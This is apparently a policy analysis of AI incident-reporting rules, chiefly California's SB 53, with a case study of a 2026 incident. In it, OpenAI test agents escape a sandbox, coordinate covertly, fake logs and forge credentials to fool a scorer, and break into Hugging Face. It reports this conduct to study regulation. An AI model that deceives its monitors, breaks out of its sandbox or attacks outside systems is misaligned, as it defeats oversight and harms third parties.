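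Neither the June order, which does not mention incident reports, nor the accord, which is voluntary, creates a legal duty to report incidents. The deadlines that Reuters reported concern teams, auditors and controls. An auditor who reads a company's logs might well discover unreported incidents, but that would help the government only if the auditor or the company told the government about them.

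The lack of a federal duty also affects the states. California's law allows officials to accept a federal incident report in place of a state one, but no federal system yet exists to produce such reports. After several AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory ones, with powers to investigate.

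### Bills and blueprints

Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ in how the regulator would learn about a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so the government would know about the model before launch. A company that used a model only in-house would not need to apply. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They could see test results the week they appeared, including those from unreleased models, and would depend much less on what managers chose to report. But most of that bill's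 measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards, which could leave developers unsure what results would get a model blocked.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, would require the most capable models to undergo CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. These limits remove most of a developer's reason to hide a dangerous result, but they also leave the release decision with the company that wants to sell the model.

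Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", including dangerous behaviour and unauthorised access to sensitive weights. A break-in by a model still in testing would probably not count. OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and in September Lehane (2026) wrote for the company, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that developers should promptly notify the victims of such break-ins. OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but was still working out which ones.

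The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks for much more in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. ARI's rules would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework that states, for every major risk, when it will notify federal authorities. Developers would write these notification triggers themselves, but a regulator would decide whether they were adequate. The regulator would also not let later versions weaken the triggers, so Anthropic could not have dropped its promise under such a rule.

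ARI would also require prompt incident reports and confidential quarterly filings on how much of the developer's research AI has automated. The filings would include the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of results that a person checks. If automation increased materially between filings, the developer would have four business days to report it. These reporting rules are modeled on US securities law, which requires companies to file quarterly accounts and report major events within days.

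| Scheme | How the government learns about a model | When | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | From the planning of a training run | No |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary access for testing | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Not under the order; the Commerce Department used export controls |
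| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations | Set by the bill's evaluation process | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations and applications for approval | Before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators inside the company | Continuously | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory evaluation; reports of incidents with deployed models | Before public release; no deadline for incidents | No |
| ARI's blueprint | Notices at set points, incident reports, filings on automated research | Quarterly; four business days for major changes in automation | Yes, in an emergency |

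ARI most directly addresses developers' fear of being punished for honesty. It would penalise knowingly false statements but never "a truthful disclosure alone". Senior officials could still halt a model in an emergency, and they might do so because of a developer's truthful report, which could cause the developer to lose months of sales. But the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's models were offline for almost three weeks in June without such a hearing.

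## California's SB 53

Congress has not required AI developers to report incidents, so that duty comes from state law, and California acted first. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they wrote in response, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, follows that approach.

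The California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made far more events reportable than its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about several kinds of event if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, even if the harm did not occur. Under SB 53, increased risk alone makes only one kind of incident reportable.

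### What counts as a critical safety incident

Any company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. The statute lists four kinds: theft of or interference with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's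 share price does not count as damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The condition about human oversight excludes a serious danger. If criminals directed a model at every step of an attack on a power grid, the model would have acted under supervision and obeyed its users, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

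A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to tell California. The duty would begin only when someone used the copy to hurt a person, perhaps years later, and only if the company learned of the connection. Officials could do much more if they were told on the day of the theft, when they could still warn other developers and look for the thieves.

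**Harm from a catastrophic risk** is the only category that covers damage to property. Read naturally, it requires harm as large as the definition of catastrophic risk specifies. A developer would then not have to report a model that escaped its control and did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone. But the statute does not settle this, and a lawyer could argue that smaller harm is enough once such a risk has begun to materialise, for example if a biological weapon capable of killing thousands kills three people.

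**Loss of control.** A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious, but the statute does not define loss of control. An agent that copied itself to outside servers against its developer's wishes would surely qualify. An agent that does its assigned task by a method nobody wanted is harder to classify. In the earlier timeline, a model disabled a hospital's booking system while working on a routine task. Its developer would have to report this if the delays injured a patient and the company accepted that it had lost control of the model.

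**Deception.** A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. This applies only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Developers need some exception for evaluations, because they regularly run tests meant to provoke deception and would otherwise have to consider reporting every instance. The exception is worded fairly narrowly. "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, so the exception would not apply if a model tricked its monitor during a test of its chemistry knowledge. A company could reply that the exception covers all its tests, because it designs them to bring out whatever the model might do. Even on the narrow reading, developers do not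 have to tell California about deception in tests designed to find it, which are the tests most likely to reveal it.

The requirement of increased risk is vaguer because the statute does not specify whether the comparison is with earlier models or with the developer's previous estimate of the risk. A developer that already expects its models to deceive it occasionally could treat another case as confirming a known risk. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides that the risk has not increased, officials receive no report that would let them question its decision.

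| Incident | What SB 53 requires | Nearest equivalent in SB 1047, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or interference with weights | Death or bodily injury | Theft, release or escape of weights, or unauthorised access to them |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | On the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable critical harm |
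| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested |
| Deception of the developer | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers shortly before the bill became law, explains that amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers made this and other changes to address opponents' concerns. Part of a broader version remains in the chapter on whistleblowers, where a theft of model weights that only damages property still counts as a critical safety incident. That definition affects which employees the law protects but doesn't change what their employer must report.

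SB 1047's broader clause would also have caused problems, because companies would have had to decide whether each unrequested action by a model demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A cautious company might have reported many of the tens of thousands of episodes that developers were examining in September 2026. But a bill could have excluded such episodes and still covered the theft of a frontier model, which is rare and easy to recognise.

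SB 53 uses the same size threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, even though Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The committee's analysis acknowledges that developers may need less computation to build a dangerous model as training becomes more efficient. The law encourages but does not require companies to report incidents with models below the threshold. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

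### Reporting an incident

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through an online portal at the state's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

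An incident report needs to contain only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. The report does not have to cover the cause, the developer's response or whether other models could do the same thing. A company that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand logs or question staff, so an official who wants more detail can only ask for it.

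If the developer discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical ...", it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer has to work out which authority is appropriate, and it does not have to be Cal OES. According to the committee's analysis, law enforcement can respond to some emergencies faster than Cal OES, but the developer must still send its report to Cal OES within the 15 days.

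The 24-hour notice rule provides less early warning than it seems to, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Incidents involving stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk qualify only if harm has already occurred, so the notice would concern a danger of further harm. Only in a case of deception could the notice come before any harm.

The committee gives the example of a developer alerting law enforcement after detecting that its model helped develop a biological weapon. If nobody has released the weapon, it has not yet harmed anyone, and it is hard to see which of the four categories applies. A court might still accept the committee's reading, since the act requires courts to construe it liberally. Lawmakers presumably wrote the duty for the minority of companies that might not otherwise call the police.

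### Confidentiality, penalties and federal rules

Incident reports are confidential, but Cal OES or the attorney general may share them within the state government or with federal officials after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. Neither has to share a report, even with an agency that could help. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If it has reviewed only one or two incidents, it may find it hard to include useful details without identifying the developer.

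A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Since these developers all have annual revenue above $500 million, a single penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Companies below the revenue threshold have the same duty to report incidents as larger ones, but the penalty clause does not mention them. A new company with ample funding but little revenue could train a frontier model, choose not to report an injury, and owe no penalty under SB 53.

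Employees can tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, including by failing to report an incident. The act itself protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on another team who found an unreported incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

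Cal OES may also let developers follow federal rules on incident reporting, if those rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's and aim to detect, assess or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declared its intent to follow the federal rules would satisfy this part of SB 53 by complying with them. The federal rules would not have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them. But a developer that broke the federal rules would also be violating California law, so even federal guidance with no legal force of its own could become binding on that developer.

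SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a defence contract required a company to keep an incident secret, state officials might never learn of it.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring capability notification. The duty applies even without an incident, and it covers models that a company never releases. It makes sense because, as the committee's analysis argues, the most serious risks may emerge well before release, while the safety reports that developers must publish cover only released models. An earlier version of the bill would have made information about internal models public, but lawmakers replaced that requirement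 with confidential summaries.

The developer must submit summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and gives Cal OES in writing. The statute does not define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the schedule. It mentions written updates "as appropriate" but does not specify any discovery that automatically requires one.

The developer also decides which tests to run and which results to treat as worrying. It cannot easily avoid assessments altogether, because it must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. But the statute does not specify what a summary should contain, so a single paragraph without test results might be enough.

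The summaries are also about risk, and a highly capable model can pose little risk if its safeguards are good. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks. If only 30 trusted employees can use the model and a monitor checks every action, the company could reasonably assess the risk from internal use as low. Its summary might then leave out the hacking ability, although this is what agencies responsible for hospitals and power companies would most want to know. Google's promise to report only unmitigated risks has the same weakness.

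In the earlier timeline, staff began using the new model on 2 March and testers discovered its hacking ability on 16 March. If the company files at the end of each quarter and finishes its assessment within two weeks, Cal OES could learn of the ability on 31 March. If the assessment takes until April, the next summary is not due until 30 June. By then the company has released the model and published a summary of its risks, as the law requires on release. The confidential summary therefore reaches the state eight weeks after the public one and four weeks after the model broke into the hospital.

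Cal OES may not be able to do much with a summary that arrives in time. It must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but does not mention forwarding these summaries. If a summary showed that a model could find flaws in hospital software, Cal OES would have no express permission under SB 53 to warn CISA. Officials might find another legal basis, but they would lose time looking for one. The duty to review reports and the annual report to the legislature also cover incidents but not the summaries.

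A developer could fill some of these gaps through its own framework. A large developer that breaks its framework can face the same penalty as one that fails to report an incident, so a promise to tell officials within a week of crossing a capability threshold would become enforceable. No such penalty applied to the voluntary promises companies made before 2026. But the risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to do something it only "aims to" do.

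### The first year

Little is publicly known about how well companies have complied since the law took effect in January 2026. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported. At the same hearing, a Cal OES official said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

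Outsiders cannot tell whether Cal OES has received any incident reports. It may have received none because there was nothing to report, which is plausible since three of the four categories require harm to have occurred. Companies may also have failed to report incidents, or reported them in confidence. The first annual report might rule out some of these explanations, but it will cover only incidents reported to Cal OES. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* makes the related point that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how many escapes have occurred during development at companies that chose not to mention them.

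The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned a company's compliance with its own safety framework, not its reporting. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework required to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

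OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

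OpenAI's reading may be right, but a company that finds an ambiguity in its safety rules at the time of a release has an obvious interest in the reading that permits the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, noted that SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release.

The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI has to publish its framework and its safety report on each new model, so anyone can compare the two. Nobody outside the company and the state could check an incident report or a summary of internal risks in this way. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

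The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes a more hopeful view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 guide to carrying out such laws, written by a team led by Scott Singer. The guide argues that governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks, and that SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later decisions. Singer had made a similar case soon after Newsom signed the bill in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), which called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

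This fairly describes the published frameworks and safety reports, which gave the Midas Project something to check. It fits incident reporting less well, because the state gets most of that evidence only after harm has occurred. The statement that the approach lets government bodies verify companies' claims is also hard to reconcile with the final text, because lawmakers removed independent audits from the bill and gave Cal OES no power to inspect a developer.

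Ziosi and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and they recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also count triage, or how officials sort incident information by urgency, among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

Cal OES can decide much of this without new legislation, and it has hired Michael Chen, one of the guide's writers. It could add optional questions to its portal about the model involved, whether the danger is continuing and whether other developers should expect the same problem. Officials could use the answers to identify reports that need a same-day call to CISA. But Cal OES cannot require companies to answer, and it may not receive reports that the law does not require.

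## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and California's reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. Cal OES told legislators the following month that SB 53 had not required a report. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident clearly don't fit, because they require injury or enormous damage. The case for the deception category is much stronger.

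### The break-in

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

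Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in software that OpenAI hosted for a different purpose, used flaws in that software to reach the internet, and found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four other services.

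OpenAI at first thought the agents wanted the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by a shortcut, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their logs and reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents had no need to attack another company.

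OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission during training; an internal team notices this and some of their messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
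| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the software they use for messages; staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its models with the break-in, and it tells Hugging Face |
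| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells legislators that the event did not meet the threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

It is less clear when OpenAI told the authorities. KQED reported that week that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED's account gives no date and names no agency. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). These accounts do not show whether any official heard about the break-in before the public did.

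### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant all of these agents to work in isolation.

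The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and a later episode in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators wrote that they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

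Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model themselves. They had about 1,300 agent logs, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

These limits matter less for the description of the attack, which OpenAI's own report largely supports, than for the question of who at OpenAI knew what. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that this question was still open. A regulator would also need to answer it, because California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. That date could be difficult to establish because, by OpenAI's own account, the staff who handled the alert on 27 June had seen the message board, but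 the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about it.

### The categories that require injury or damage

Applying SB 53 here assumes that at least one of the two models was above the law's size threshold.

The category that covers stealing or interfering with a model's weights requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI's account describes the theft of credentials, code and data but mentions no injuries.

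Loss of control also requires death or injury. Apart from that, the term fairly describes what happened. For three days, hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until a week after the attack ended. OpenAI more cautiously calls the event a "warning shot" that shows loss-of-control incidents are possible, which leaves open whether this was one. The company did not have to settle that question for California, because nobody was injured.

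Harm from a catastrophic risk is a closer fit, because the definition of such a risk includes a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. But the definition also specifies 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nothing in the published accounts suggests harm near that scale. A lawyer could argue for the looser reading, under which smaller harm is enough once a catastrophic risk has begun to materialise. The agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a further change, which nobody accepted. If they had tampered with files that other companies download from Hugging Face, the damage could have spread widely. But the lawyer would still have to show that damage above $1 billion was a foreseeable and material risk, which is harder because the agents were focused narrowly on their test scores.

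### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. Under the full clause, which FindLaw reproduces from the part of the law on whistleblowers, the deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

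There is good evidence that agents used deceptive techniques. Agents extensively researched how to fake, edit and delete their own logs because they expected the scorer to read them. Some made a log show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the logs they evaluated. All the fakes they saw were small experiments and easy to spot, and they found no agent that had successfully rewritten its log afterwards. Agents also forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's software accepted as genuine.

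A scorer that reads logs to catch cheating is a kind of monitoring, although OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the people or systems that watch for dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI and the outside investigators relied on the same logs to find out what had happened. It probably does not matter that this scorer existed only in the agents' reasoning, because the clause concerns techniques a model uses "to subvert" monitoring, and that phrase describes an aim and does not require success.

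**The evaluation exception.** ExploitGym tests hacking, and its instructions allowed agents to use only the intended flaw. OpenAI did not design it to test whether agents would fake their logs. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, which is the most natural reading, the exception does not apply to the faked logs.

Journalists have read the exception more broadly. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. But the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be unnecessary if lawmakers had wanted to exclude everything that happens during a test. The broad reading is more plausible for the forged credentials, because a hacking test rewards a model for defeating security controls and forging a credential is a common way to do that. It is less plausible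 for an agent hiding how it had found an answer, because nothing in the test rewarded that.

Some of the earlier episodes happened outside evaluations. In May, agents in training tried to get round OpenAI's restrictions while working on ordinary tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet. The exception could not cover those episodes, but they also involved less deception. For example, an agent that leaves an open request for a missing file has broken a rule without obviously tricking anyone.

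OpenAI's own statements are the best evidence that catastrophic risk increased. OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A company that had considered such an attack unlikely would have had good reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

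One argument on the other side is that OpenAI was testing the models without the safeguards its customers' models have. OpenAI also found later that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but not about internal use, where the break-in began and which SB 53 also covers.

The other, stronger argument is about grammar. The clause requires the model to use deception in a manner that demonstrates increased risk, so deceiving its developer during an event that was alarming for some other reason is not enough. The attack on Hugging Face demonstrated much more about risk than a few clumsy experiments with logs did. If officials consider the faked logs alone, OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting them.

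Wijk and colleagues found, however, that the attack grew out of a joint project to fool the scorer, and that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The break-in was therefore part of the attempted deception. Hundreds of agents were willing to attack another company to deceive their developer more effectively, which does suggest a greater risk.

SB 53's statement of purpose also favours requiring a report. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that timely reporting lets the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Since courts must construe the act liberally, it is probably best read as requiring OpenAI to report the deception. But the clause is vague enough that a court could reasonably disagree.

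### The Office's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly committee on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". The investigators did not publish their evidence about the faked logs until 26 August. Snow may have known about it from OpenAI, but if he relied on public information, he judged the event without the facts most relevant to the deception category.

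The deadline might not have passed when he spoke. If OpenAI had discovered the faked logs on 31 July, at the end of the investigators' first visit, its report would have been due on 15 August. A report on the break-in itself would have been due on 4 August, counting from 20 July.

In September, when the evidence was already public, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. This is true, and a good reason not to require a report whenever criminals steal a company's customer list, but it leaves open whether a developer must report that its own models tried to falsify the records it uses to check on them.

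Cal OES may have learned of the break-in from OpenAI's regular summaries of risk from internal use, since the research model was being used internally. If OpenAI files these summaries every three months and assessed the break-in as part of that risk, Cal OES should have received a summary covering it by the autumn. The summaries are confidential, so the public would not know.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the same hearing it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report. This partly explains her complaint that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If lawmakers set a threshold above anything happening at the time, a year without reports doesn't show whether companies are obeying the law.

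### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because the bill's category for autonomous behaviour that no user requested required only a demonstrable increase in the risk of a critical harm, not proof of an injury or a deception. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but that would have been difficult after it had called the event unprecedented.

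The report would not have come early, however. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours, and OpenAI connected its models with the break-in on 20 July, so the attorney general could have received the report as late as 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. The bill would have helped more if it had also covered the warnings in May, June and early July, but OpenAI's staff had not treated those as signs of a much greater danger.

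Calvin instead emphasised SB 1047's compulsory audits. An auditor with a legal right to examine OpenAI would not have had to agree to exclude the company's own conduct. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years.

Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets. Khanna preferred federal regulation by a new AI safety institute. Federal regulation would avoid different rules in different states, but the United States had no such regulator when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

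### Later disclosures and the state's investigation

The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described another unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By September, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' working systems. Reuters then linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these events.

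The German case is the most troubling for a system that relies on voluntary disclosure, because it was reporters who revealed the website hijacking, more than three months later. OpenAI did announce the Hugging Face break-in, but only after the victim had made it public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Some were much milder than a break-in, and the count covers only incidents that METR could find.

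California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. He then subpoenaed the company for more information about the security of its models and the risks they pose, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Unlike Cal OES, Bonta can compel OpenAI to produce evidence, and he could ask a court to decide whether the deception category applied.

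### The argument over near misses

A company could see the warnings before the break-in as near misses. Agents had broken out of their restrictions, but nobody outside had noticed any harm, and staff could repair the software and carry on. A duty to report such events might have alerted officials earlier, depending on the reporting deadline.

| What OpenAI's staff noticed | Date | Due under a 72-hour limit | Due under a 15-day limit |
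|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Suspicious activity traced to agents in the hacking test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents in control of internal software | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Only the report on the May episode would have been due before then under a 15-day limit, but all three reports would have been due under a 72-hour limit.

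Officials could have done little with the reports alone, because Cal OES has no power to stop a test. The main benefit might have come from having to write them. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had already used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users in May. The company has no evidence linking this to the July break-in. But if it had investigated the May episode closely enough to describe it to a regulator, it might have warned Hugging Face about the credentials. A report would also have had to pass through someone senior, so the leaders handling the July outage might have known about the message board.

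Other developers could have learned from the reports too. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. A developer that knew this would have had reason to search its own systems.

The usual objection to requiring reports of near misses is that they are too common. It has some force here, since companies were already examining tens of thousands of episodes in September. OpenAI says AI systems have always cheated on tasks, mostly through simple shortcuts such as finding answers on public websites. If every shortcut counted as a near miss, the few important reports would be hard to find.

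OpenAI also probably would not have recognised these events as reportable. On-call staff saw no need to stop a test on 27 June, so they were unlikely to call the company's lawyers. A legal duty might have made them more careful, but only if it clearly described what they were seeing.

Companies might also respond to a reporting duty by monitoring their models less. OpenAI already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. A developer that must report whatever its monitors find has a reason to leave them off, unless the law also requires monitoring. It has a similar reason not to invite outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, in making some judgement calls while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from asking for an independent investigation.

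Bloomberg Government described a compromise from The Future Society that would require reports of grave events and leave reports of near misses voluntary. Under that compromise, the staff who let the test continue would have decided whether to report the warnings before the break-in. Reporting the break-in itself might also have been voluntary, since it killed nobody and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure.

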